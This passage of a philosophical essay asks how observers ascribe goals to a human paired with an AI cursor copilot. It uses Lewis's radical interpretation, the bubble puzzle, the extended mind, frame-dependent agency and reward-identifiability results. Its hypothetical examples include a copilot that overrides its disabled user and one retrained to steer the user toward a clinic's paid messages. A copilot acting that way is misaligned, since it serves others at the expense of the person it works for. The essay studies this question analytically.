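Lewis granted that some indeterminacy is hard to deny. Often no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, and different ways of balancing the constraints may lead to different compromises. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that this could happen under the constraints found so far, he wrote, it would show that some constraint was still missing.

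This refusal protects the cursor pair less than it might seem to. None of the three interpretations is perfect unless the interpreter can dismiss the 20 errors as bad luck rather than something the pair did, and a tie between imperfect interpretations is the kind of indeterminacy Lewis was prepared to accept. A pair whose components have different goals also somewhat resembles the compulsive thief.

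Lewis thought it was empirically well confirmed that nearly every human being has a set of beliefs and desires that more or less satisfies the principles. Nobody has comparable evidence about pairs of humans and machines, which is a further problem with applying a theory of persons to them.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, made the theory less individualistic. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain physical state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. One calculator might have a defect that gives the state an unusual role, but we would still say that it has that number in the register, because that is the best interpretation of the state in 58Cs generally. Similarly, Karl might count as desiring fame because he is in a state that the best interpretation of human beings identifies as a desire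 for fame, even if an interpreter who looked at him alone would never guess it.

To apply this rule to the cursor pair, the interpreter has to decide what kind of thing the pair is. One possible kind is pairs of a disabled user and an assistive device. If the best interpretation of most such pairs is that they want what the user wants, then a pair whose copilot constantly overrides its user may also want what the user wants, and be defective. Another possible kind is systems running version 4 of the copilot. If version 4 nearly always prevails over its users, the best interpretation may be that such systems want what the copilot favours, and that this pair is a normal specimen.

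Lewis foresaw this difficulty and wrote that if it is unclear which kind Karl belongs to, and the candidate kinds give conflicting results, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. He suggested that we can still ascribe either only the attitudes that all the best interpretations agree on or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them assigns. On the first approach, the cursor pair wants X on agreement trials and has no definite goal on the evening with the chess game. On the second, it wants both the message and the game that evening.

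### Natural properties and the bubble puzzle

Lewis later added another constraint in response to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that an interpreter can always reassign the references of words so that an ideal theory is true. Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what people mean. For example, suppose "grue" applies to green things until some date and to blue things afterwards. Until that date, someone who talks about green emeralds behaves just like someone who talks about grue ones. Lewis held that the speaker means green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not.

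Naturalness would exclude some strange interpretations of the cursor pair, such as that it wants X until the end of the month and Y after that. It would also count against a goal that follows the person on weekdays and the copilot at weekends. But it would leave both "the item that the person wants" and "the item that the copilot favours", and neither is obviously the more natural goal.

Lewis sketched one argument that interpreters need something like naturalness, and Williams (2016) developed it as the "bubble puzzle" in *Representational Scepticism*. Williams asks whether an interpreter who knows all of Karl's evidence and all his dispositions to choose could work out his beliefs and desires just by assuming that he is rational.

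In his example, Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that they fly up and he can catch them. The obvious interpretation is that Karl believes he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. The deviant interpretation is that he believes he lives in a bubble a few hundred miles across, beyond which the world is nothing like what he would expect, and wants to be rich inside the bubble. Both interpretations make it rational to hit the seesaw.

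Williams then shows that this works for every choice Karl could make. He sorts possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds belong to the same cell if none of Karl's possible evidence or actions distinguishes them. In the version of decision theory that Williams uses, the value of a cell is the average of the values of its worlds, weighted by their probabilities:

v(c) = Σ p(w | c) × v(w)

Suppose the cell in which Karl gets the money contains an ordinary world and a bubble world. Given that he is in this cell, Karl assigns the ordinary world a probability of 90% and a value of 10, and the bubble world a probability of 10% and a value of 0. The cell is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If the interpreter swaps both the probabilities and the values, the cell is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10, which is also 9. Karl's choices depend only on the probabilities and values of whole cells, and new evidence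 never separates worlds within a cell. The interpreter can therefore rearrange the probabilities and values within cells in this way without changing anything Karl is disposed to do.

The proof depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts. Williams notes that the original argument fails under Lewis's own theory, though he describes ways to generalise it. The size of the bubble depends on what counts as perception and action. It has to include the stars if Karl perceives the stars themselves, but shrinks to Karl if he perceives only his own sensations.

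The puzzle therefore applies to the copilot in a less exotic form. Suppose the copilot receives a signal but never learns what the person really wanted. A world in which the person wanted X and one in which they wanted Y then belong to the same cell if the signal and the selection are the same in both. Suppose also that when the copilot answers a certain signal with X, there is an 80% chance that the person wanted X. One interpretation is that the copilot cares about satisfying the person and values success at 1 and failure at 0, so selecting X has an expected value of 0.8. Another is that it doesn't care about the person at all and assigns a value of 0.8 to answering that signal with X. If the interpreter makes the same substitution for every signal and selection, the two interpretations fit the copilot's entire policy equally well.

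Neither interpretation of the copilot is absurd, so a rule against absurd interpretations would not help here. Interpreting the person and the copilot as a pair might help, because the person knows what they wanted. If this knowledge counts as part of the pair's evidence, the two worlds belong to different cells. An interpreter of the pair could then distinguish a system that responds to the person's wishes from one that responds only to the signal, though an interpreter of the copilot alone could not.

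Williams describes three reactions to the puzzle. The first, which he calls astonishingly radical, is to accept that there is no fact about whether people think about distant stars. The second is to give up the idea that beliefs and desires are whatever makes sense of an agent's evidence and actions. The third, which was Lewis's, is to conclude that there is another constraint still to be found.

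### Whether further constraints would settle the matter

Earlier searches for constraints succeeded, which is a reason to keep searching. Lewis added natural properties in response to Putnam. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, adds feelings by letting an interpreter use how pleasant or unpleasant things feel to the agent as part of her basic data about its desires. She could then take the person's frustration when the cursor lands on Y as evidence that the person wanted X. But she could take it as evidence of what the pair wants only if she had already decided that the pair feels whatever the person feels. So even if the copilot has no feelings, and the person's are the only ones available, that alone doesn't make the person's goal the pair's.

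Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, doubt that stricter standards of rationality could choose between rival interpretations even of a single person. They consider the view that the correct interpretation is the one that makes an agent most rational, both in its beliefs given its evidence and in its actions given its beliefs and desires. Either the same evidence sometimes permits different beliefs, or it never does.

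If the same evidence can permit more than one set of beliefs, rationality does not determine which beliefs Karl has. For example, two versions of Karl have seen the same few green emeralds, and both are disposed to look for the next one. The bolder Karl is convinced that it will be green, and he loves green emeralds. The more cautious Karl thinks that it might be blue, and he would love that too. They have the same evidence and could have all the same dispositions to act. If evidence instead always permits exactly one set of beliefs, the interpreter can assign Karl those beliefs and then choose whatever desires make sense of his actions. But this interpretation makes Karl perfectly rational, and no real person is perfectly rational.

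The second half of this dilemma would again allow the interpretation that the cursor pair wants whatever it ends up selecting. To rule this out on grounds of rationality alone, the interpreter must know that some desires are irrational whatever one believes. Philosophers usually cite a basic desire for a saucer of mud, but Buchanan and Dogramaci point out that it is hard to think of many more examples. A preference for chess over a message from a physiotherapist is a matter of taste, like a preference for green gemstones.

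In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that several common objections to Lewis's theory rest on myths about how it is supposed to work. The Principle of Charity, for instance, does constrain desires, because it requires Karl's desires to come from values like ours. But the same principle gave Anna, Ben and Carla three different goals.

The opposite view is that constraints only record the interpreter's choice. Quine came close to this when he said that translators prefer "rabbit" for practical reasons. Carla's interpretation also suggests it, because someone with other opinions about what copilots are for would have ascribed a different goal to the same pair. But it does not follow that an interpreter can ascribe whatever she likes. Bennett defends a position of this sort in his reply to Dennett. He denies Dennett's claim that he thinks ascriptions of belief and desire can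 always be highly determinate. He accepts that there is some indeterminacy, possibly a great deal, and says he has no idea how much. But he objects that Dennett makes the step from behaviour to thoughts look like guesswork under two mild rules, when it can be a disciplined procedure.

In Bennett's treatment of error, a frog that snaps at a piece of bark the size of a fly is still trying to get food, because the situation resembles, to the frog's senses, others in which the same movement would have brought it a fly. Suppose that X and Y swap places and the cursor goes to Y. This is an understandable mistake for a system that wants X if that system is the copilot, which reads only positions, but not if it is the person, who reads the labels. Bennett's rule gives a definite answer in each case, whatever the interpreter would like to be true, but the answers differ because the rule refers to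 the senses of whichever system she is interpreting.

Bennett also rejects the idea that meaning and thought must be equally indeterminate. Sentences have separately meaningful parts, which can make their meaning more definite than the thoughts of a creature without language. So the person's statement "I wanted X" could have a definite meaning even if there is no definite answer to what the pair wanted.

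Lewis is confident that two perfect interpretations would reveal a missing constraint. His view is hard to refute, because he would treat any counterexample as a reason to keep looking. But someone might invent a constraint merely to break the tie. If an interpreter adopted the rule that the human's goal wins whenever two interpretations of a human-AI pair are equally good, the rule would select the human's goal only because the interpreter prefers that answer. Natural properties are more plausibly discovered than invented, because pieces of gold resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, regardless of what anyone is trying to interpret. Someone who thinks that the pair has a definite goal needs a constraint with similar independent support that can also distinguish the person's goal from the copilot's. The constraints proposed so far begin to do that only after the interpreter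 has decided whether she is interpreting the person, the copilot or the pair.

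## Choosing the boundary of the system being interpreted

Anna, Ben and Carla inferred different goals because each drew the system's boundary in a different place. Drawing a boundary means deciding what belongs to the system and what to its surroundings. Until an observer has done this, she cannot say what the system perceives or does, so she has no behaviour for a goal to explain. In the cursor case, she can draw the boundary in at least four ways.

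| System | Input | Output | Candidate goal | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The screen with its labels, and the rest of the person's day | Brain activity that the implant can detect | The item the person wants | The implant, the copilot, the screen and everyone else |
| The copilot | A rough direction from the implant, the positions of the items, past clicks | The path of the cursor | The item that its training led it to favour | The person, the implant and the screen |
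| The pair | The screen with its labels, and the rest of the person's day | The choice of X or Y | The person's goal, the copilot's goal or a blend | The screen, the company and other people |
| The pair and the company | All of the above, plus sales figures and data from other users | Choices between X and Y, and new versions of the copilot | Perhaps a commercial goal | Other users, competitors and regulators |

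The person and the copilot are each part of the other's environment until the observer treats them as one system. The rough direction from the implant is an input to the copilot, but for someone interpreting the pair it is an internal detail, like a nerve impulse.

Including the company in the system affects what counts as a change of goal. Suppose X is again a message from the physiotherapist and Y a game of chess, and the physiotherapist's clinic pays the company for every message a user opens. In March the pair mostly picks chess in the evenings. On 1 April the company updates the copilot, and from then on the pair mostly picks the message. Someone interpreting the pair will probably say that its goal changed overnight because of outside interference. Someone interpreting the pair and the company together can say that the system's goal was always to earn the clinic's fees, and that it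 got better at this in April. If all 100 agreement trials took place between two updates, they cannot reveal this difference.

### Four conditions of agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether something is an agent depends on choices like these. They start from an existing account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They claim that an observer must make a commitment of her own before she can apply each of these four conditions, and they call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

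One choice an observer makes in interpreting a system is where to draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. An observer could reasonably count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing.

To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, the observer needs something like a list of causal variables. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues had already noted that the choice of variables can determine whether an agent shows up in a causal model. If the observer's model of the cursor contains only the person's signal and the final selection, the person looks like the source of the movement. If she adds the copilot's training, the copilot may look like a source as well.

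The observer also needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as Dennett's test of usefulness. Without one, she can say that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

Finally, she has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. If X and Y swap places and the copilot steers to the new position of X, one observer may say it adapted, while another may say it applied the same fixed rule to a new input. By the second observer's standard, the copilot doesn't adapt until the company retrains it.

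Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof, although they suspect the building blocks for both already exist. They also call the observer's commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong. They later ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and if any are, the choice isn't arbitrary.

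They anticipate the objection that the boundary is unlike the other three commitments, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to talk about, and different systems naturally have different properties. They reply that their conclusion would hold without the boundary, because the other three conditions also depend on a frame. That may be enough for their purposes, but someone trying to find out what the cursor pair wants should keep the boundary separate from the rest.

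### The boundary in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns which actions bring the most reward. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows mathematically that the optimal policy, which earns the most reward on average, can depend on where a researcher draws the boundary between agent and environment. For example, programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. A researcher can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the program will run identically either way. But if the shrinking belongs to the agent, the agent receives the full image, and an optimal policy could use details that the shrinking removes.

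The implant reduces the person's intention to a rough direction, much as the program reduces the image. Suppose for simplicity that there are two items, that the person wants each half the time, and that the rough direction points to the wrong one on one trial in five. The copilot does not favour either item and receives a reward whenever the cursor reaches the one the person wants. If the person and the implant are part of the environment, the copilot's best policy is to follow the direction, which succeeds 80% of the time. If they are part of the agent, an optimal policy could depend on what the person wants, and it would succeed every time. Following the direction is therefore optimal if the agent is the copilot alone, but well short of optimal if the agent also includes the person and the implant.

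The success rate is 80% wherever the researcher draws the system's boundary. As Jiang points out, the average reward that a given policy earns does not depend on the boundary, and anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. The boundary changes only the standard of comparison, which matters to an observer who infers goals by assuming that a system does roughly the best it can. Out of 100 trials, she must explain 20 failures if she is interpreting the pair, but none if she is interpreting the copilot.

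Jiang also describes a case in which two boundaries give a player different reasons for acting. At the end of a game, the player wins a prize with probability *p*, which is at least one half and depends on earlier moves. A sensible player tries to make *p* as high as possible. In another description of the ending, the player enters room A with probability *p* and otherwise enters room B. Button A wins the prize in room A, and button B wins it in room B. A player who cannot tell the rooms apart should always press button A, and so still wins with probability *p* and has reason to raise it. But a player who can tell them apart wins every time and has no reason to care about *p*.

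An observer of the two players would see one working hard to raise *p* and the other ignoring it, although both want the same prize. Jiang concludes that recordings of a player who sees more can be useless for training a learner who sees less. Recordings of people using an ordinary mouse might likewise be a poor guide for a copilot, because those people never had to cope with a noisy implant.

### Gas that wants to shrink

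Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that goal-directed behaviour can appear or vanish depending on what the observer defines as the agent. In her account, a system with a goal can begin in many different states and still end up in one of a few. A football, for example, might be anywhere in the stadium before it ends up in the net. The system's entropy falls, which here means roughly that there are fewer states it might be in. Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, information about the starting state cannot disappear, so it must have gone somewhere outside the system.

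Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so all the gas eventually collects on the left. An observer who looks only at the gas can say that it wants to shrink, and will predict its behaviour quite well. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule came from. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, the entropy stays constant, and by Samengo's criterion the behaviour is no longer goal-directed.

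The cursor resembles the gas because it can start anywhere on the screen and usually finishes on X. By this criterion, the cursor on its own has the goal of reaching X. Samengo writes that ascribing agency is "all about ignoring who really did the job", and here the observer has ignored both the person and the copilot. If she includes both in the system, along with the copilot's log of starting positions and every other trace of where the cursor began, the entropy no longer falls.

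Samengo's criterion is hard to accept as a complete account of goals. It seems to require the observer to leave a person's memory of where the cursor started outside the system, yet having that memory doesn't stop the person from wanting X. The criterion is also met wherever entropy falls locally, and Samengo concedes that this requires little of the world and a lot of the observer. She adds that observers ascribe goals only when doing so makes prediction easier. If the demon stopped working at weekends, for instance, it would be less useful to say that the gas wants to shrink. Her example does show that a fall in entropy, which is one physical sign of a goal, can occur inside one boundary but not inside a larger one.

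### Whether the copilot is part of the person

So far the observer has been free to put the copilot on either side of the system's boundary. But if the copilot is really part of the person's mind, an observer who separates them is making a mistake.

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a mind can include objects outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and records whatever he learns in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition and remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga. They conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

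They identify four features that make this plausible:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are less sure that the last feature is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark lists only the other three as criteria. He says these criteria include a brain implant that rotates images on command but exclude Google on a phone, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there.

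The copilot is at least as constant in the person's life as the notebook is in Otto's, since the person cannot move the cursor without it. It is also available whenever the implant picks up a signal. But the person probably does not automatically endorse what it does. A person who wants to open the message may accept the copilot's selection without a thought, but one who wants to play chess will be annoyed when the message opens. The person also never endorsed the copilot's preference for X, which came from the developers.

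These criteria concern beliefs, but the observer wants to know about goals. Clark and Chalmers come closest to discussing goals when they briefly mention a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals, which they say might even be a case of extended desire. A copilot that has learned which friends the person likes to write to is similar to this waiter, while one that favours the clinic's messages is more like a waiter who recommends whatever the kitchen needs to sell. One copilot could do both, and then only part of it would belong to the person's mind.

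In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Neurons make muscles contract, but they are not part of the muscles. Similarly, the copilot doesn't become part of the person's mind just because the person relies on it all day. Adams and Aizawa think that whether a device is part of the mind depends on what kind of process goes on inside it. In *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) defends the extended mind against them but notes that they accept it as logically possible.

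Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve some content that doesn't derive its meaning from convention. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test because their meaning comes only from social convention. The copilot might pass. Training produced the numbers inside it without anyone agreeing on what they should mean, so if they represent what the person wants, they don't obviously do so by convention.

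Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from consumer electronics. Their evidence is that people can use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and digital cameras cannot. This evidence is weaker now that some machines do all three. But those machines may still do them differently from the brain, which would be enough for the argument.

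Even if Adams and Aizawa are right, an observer can still interpret the person and the copilot as one system. Neurons are not part of muscles, but both are part of an animal that walks to a river to drink. Miehling and colleagues likewise think that a group of simple agents and humans can have collective agency, which doesn't require any member to be part of another's mind. But close coupling alone doesn't show that the pair has a goal of its own, any more than it shows that the copilot is part of the person.

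### Whether agency can depend on a frame and still be objective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to the idea of frame-dependence because they say it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself".

Kagan and colleagues prefer to begin with how a system processes information, which they think researchers can measure in both living and artificial systems. They distinguish three classes. Class I systems react to their inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change in response to what the system has done before. They argue that only a Class III system can be an agent, although belonging to Class III isn't enough to make it one.

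A system's class also depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Between updates, the copilot keeps a history of clicks and processes it by fixed rules, which puts it in Class II. The copilot and the company that retrains it on those clicks together form a Class III system. The person and the copilot together are also in Class III, because the person learns and a system's class is that of the most complex processing it contains. Kagan and colleagues say that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system is inside another.

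This suggests a reply to their objection. The copilot alone is in Class II and the copilot with the company is in Class III, and both statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Similarly, a seated train passenger can be at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, without motion being a matter of opinion. Samengo's observer can also choose whether to include the demon in the system, but that choice doesn't affect whether the entropy of the gas falls.

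The reply is convincing for boundaries but less so for the rest of a reference frame. Abel and colleagues also include in the frame a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. If an observer's principle is that a goal is meaningful only if a human has it, then the pair may have the person's goal and not the copilot's relative to her frame, but only because she built that answer into it. A simple calculation also converts one of the train passenger's two speeds into the other, whereas observers with different principles about meaningful goals may have no way to convert between their answers. Kagan and colleagues therefore have a reasonable complaint about frames that contain such principles, but not about the need to specify a boundary.

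### What remains open once the boundary is fixed

Two observers may ascribe different goals because they have drawn different boundaries, and sometimes it is unclear where the boundary is. Clark and Chalmers accept that in intermediate cases there may be no definite answer to whether someone has an extended belief, and the same could be true of whether the copilot is part of the person. Observers can avoid this problem by agreeing on exactly what to interpret, such as the person, the implant and version 4 of the copilot. If they still ascribe different goals, the difference must have another cause.

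They may still disagree about this system's goal. Even if they agree to interpret only the pair, the agreement trials fit the rival interpretations equally well. Conflict trials might favour one interpretation, or they might produce a record like Ella's. If no further fact then favoured one interpretation, the pair's goal would be indeterminate even within an agreed boundary.

A narrower boundary doesn't guarantee a single answer either, because the bubble puzzle arises even if the observers agree to interpret only the copilot.

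## Why a single behaviour is compatible with many goals

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla agree to interpret only the pair, and that they know its whole policy instead of a record of 100 trials. They know how likely the pair is to select each item on any screen, after any kind of day. For simplicity, every screen shows only X and Y. On agreement trials, the pair selects X 80% of the time. On conflict trials, in which the person wants Y and the copilot favours X, it selects Y two times in three. The observers would learn nothing from watching more trials, but they can still ask which goals are compatible with this policy.

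### Goals for which a policy is optimal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, offer a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built for a purpose she may not know. She knows the robot's policy, which takes in sensor readings and outputs actions, possibly at random. She wants to find every consistent way of treating the robot as an agent.

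To attribute a goal to a robot, a theorist invents an environment that takes in the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment also registers success or no success, which the robot never observes. The robot's supposed goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. If no other policy would do better in this environment than the robot's own, the theorist may say that the robot believes it is in such an environment and is trying to succeed there. McGregor and colleagues call this a permissible attribution. The invented environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the robot believes. It also specifies the robot's goal.

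Under this test, the cursor pair's permissible goals depend on whether it faces one agreement trial or an endless series. In a single trial, if selecting X were more likely to bring success than selecting Y, a system that always selected X would do better than the pair, which selects Y a fifth of the time. The pair's policy is therefore optimal only if X and Y are equally good, so "the pair wants X" is not permissible. In an endless series, a pair that selects X four times in five is certain to reach both X and Y at least once, so reaching X and reaching Y are both permissible goals.

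### A theorem about deterministic policies

Every policy has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. In an environment where success never occurs, all policies do equally badly, so every policy is optimal. A more informative attribution would make the system's policy the only optimal one, so someone who knew the goal could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues show that such an attribution exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

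Half of the proof extends the point about the single trial. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, so its probability of success is an average of theirs. At least one of those policies must do at least as well as the average, so the random policy can never be the only optimal one.

For the other half, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, construct an environment out of the policy itself. For a pair that never acts at random, the environment shows a random screen at each step and gives a 75% chance of success as long as the pair has always done exactly what its policy prescribes. If the pair ever does anything else, it can no longer succeed. The pair is certain to succeed eventually, whereas any other policy might depart from the prescribed behaviour before its first success and so might fail. The 75% is arbitrary, but it has to be below 100%,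 because after a guaranteed success on the first step nothing the pair did would matter.

This attribution credits the pair with believing that it has no chance of reaching its goal unless it behaves exactly as it does. The same attribution works just as well for a thermostat, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. McGregor and colleagues therefore call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They grant that it is not mathematically surprising, but present it as a challenge for anyone who hopes to distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour, for instance with a score of goal-directedness.

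The theorem shows that an interpretation needs more than consistency to justify it. It does not refute Dennett, who would dismiss the constructed environment for the same reason he dismissed the lectern's supposed wish to stay put.

The theorem compares a policy with all others, and it can fail if the system has limited memory. The standard example is an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants to turn off at the second but cannot remember passing any. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Of the policies available to the driver, only this random one is optimal. The same reasoning applies to a cursor pair that cannot remember its past selections and whose goal is to select X exactly four times and then Y. If it selects X with probability *p* each time and Y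 otherwise, its chance of success is *p*⁴(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.8. The policy that looked like wanting X and erring one time in five is therefore also optimal for this goal, given the pair's limited memory.

For systems without such limits, an observer cannot eliminate any of these attributions by checking whether they still make sense as time passes. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after any new sensor reading. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, but also assumes that the system has not succeeded yet. This assumption is reasonable because a system whose goal is to succeed only once has nothing left to gain after a success. The forgetful pair, however, fails the check. After it selects X once, the updated goal is to select X three more times and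 then Y, for which the best *p* is 0.75, but the pair still selects X 80% of the time.

### A stricter test that interprets internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set stricter requirements for an interpretation. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which rewards depend on a hidden state that the agent can infer only from imperfect signals. The observer knows a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour, and must interpret each internal state as a belief about the hidden state. In one of their examples, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. For this interpretation to hold, the number must change according to Bayes' rule whenever a signal arrives. The machine must also give the best output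 for that belief, which in this example is one output below 0.1188 and another above it.

The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. The hidden state and the rewards need not exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never observes the rewards.

Some systems fail this test. Suppose the same internal state and signal can lead to either X or Y, purely by chance. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief, and the definition pairs each belief with one output, so no interpretation fits both outcomes unless it assigns the signal zero probability. The cursor pair fails if its 80% is due to pure chance, but it might pass if differences in its inputs explain every selection of Y.

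But any deterministic machine can be interpreted as updating its beliefs perfectly and choosing optimal outputs. The observer can suppose that the hidden state is a copy of the machine's internal state, and that the machine earns a reward of 1 for giving the output it actually gives. Interpreting internal states as beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee that only a sensible goal will fit.

Biehl and Virgo chose their assumptions for precision and do not claim that these are realistic. The assumptions exclude systems that follow Bayes' rule only approximately, and so presumably exclude any pair with a human in it.

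### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. The observer usually knows the real environment, so she doesn't have to infer the system's beliefs as well as its goal. She describes the environment by its states, the actions available in each and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each such step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policies are those with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

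Even then, a reward function that gives zero at every step fits every policy, because all policies earn the same total and are therefore optimal. An observer can often rule this function out by assuming that the system takes each of its optimal actions at least occasionally, since under zero reward it would then sometimes take every available action. But this doesn't work for the cursor pair, which selects both X and Y, as a system with zero reward might.

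Less trivially, an observer can choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states in which the task has ended, and change the reward for a step from state *s* to state *s′* as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a bonus for arriving in a state and a penalty for leaving it. Because of the discount, the bonus for arriving exactly cancels the penalty for leaving one step later. Over a whole run, only the penalty for leaving the starting state remains, and the system can't change where it started, so the optimal policies stay the same.

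For example, suppose a pair that makes no errors has its cursor on either X or Y and at each step chooses where the cursor goes next. The discount factor is one half. Under R, the pair earns 1 whenever the cursor ends a step on X. For R′, the observer sets Φ(X) = 4 and Φ(Y) = 0.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| From X to X | 1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| From X to Y | 0 | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 |
| From Y to X | 1 | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 |
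| From Y to Y | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

R and R′ look very different, but the same behaviour is best under both. Under R′, the pair loses 1 for every step it stays on X and nothing for staying on Y. If it starts on X and stays there forever, it earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 under R and −2 under R′. If it moves to Y and stays there, it earns 0 under R and −4 under R′, so staying on X is better by 2 in both cases. If it starts on Y, moving to X and staying there earns 2 under either reward function, while staying on Y earns 0.

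Potential shaping is only part of the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out exactly how much an observer could learn about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). Even if the observer knows every optimal action in each state, she can still assign the states any values she likes. The policy is optimal for any rewards under which those actions achieve the assigned values and all other actions fall short, by any amount.

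An observer can learn more from a pair that makes errors than from one that behaves perfectly. Suppose the observer assumes that the pair is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with how much better that option is. The observer can then infer the strength of the pair's preferences as well as their direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only remaining sources of ambiguity are potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same.

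On this assumption, the cursor pair has a definite goal. The blend gives the person's goal a weight of *w* and the copilot's a weight of 1 − *w*. On agreement trials, X is worth 1 more than Y and the pair selects it with odds of 4 to 1, so an advantage of 1 produces odds of 4. On conflict trials, the person's item is worth *w* and the copilot's is worth 1 − *w*, so the person's item has an advantage of 2*w* − 1. The pair selects it with odds of 2 to 1, and solving 4^(2*w* − 1) = 2 gives *w* = 0.75. The pair's goal is apparently three parts the person's and one part the copilot's. But this depends on an assumption about how the pair turns its goal into choices, and the observers can't tell from the policy whether that assumption is true.

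### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

A planner is the procedure, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knows a human's policy but not the planner cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the observed policy from it. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

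The cursor pair's policy therefore splits in many ways, including these five:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| The blend with a weight of 0.75 on the person | Usually selects the better item |
| The exact opposite of that blend | Usually selects the worse item |
| None | Has a fixed habit of selecting X on 80% of agreement trials and Y on two-thirds of conflict trials |
| The person's goal | Pursues the goal but fails on a fifth of agreement trials and a third of conflict trials, when the copilot spoils the movement |
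| The copilot's goal | Pursues the goal but fails on a fifth of agreement trials and two-thirds of conflict trials, when the person's signal pulls the cursor away |

Armstrong and Mindermann use versions of the first three splits that exist for every policy. A system may be rational and want to do whatever it does, be anti-rational and want the opposite, or want nothing and act from habit. They work with deterministic policies but note that the same setting can represent pseudo-random ones.

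The observers now know that on conflict trials the pair selects the person's item twice as often as the copilot's. Most people would take this as strong evidence for the person's goal, because the copilot's goal requires a planner that fails most of the time. That inference seems sensible, but it relies on a preference for planners that fail less often, which, like Lewis's Rationalization Principle, is something the observers assume rather than learn from the pair. If they apply this preference without restraint, they will again conclude that the pair's goal is to do whatever it does.

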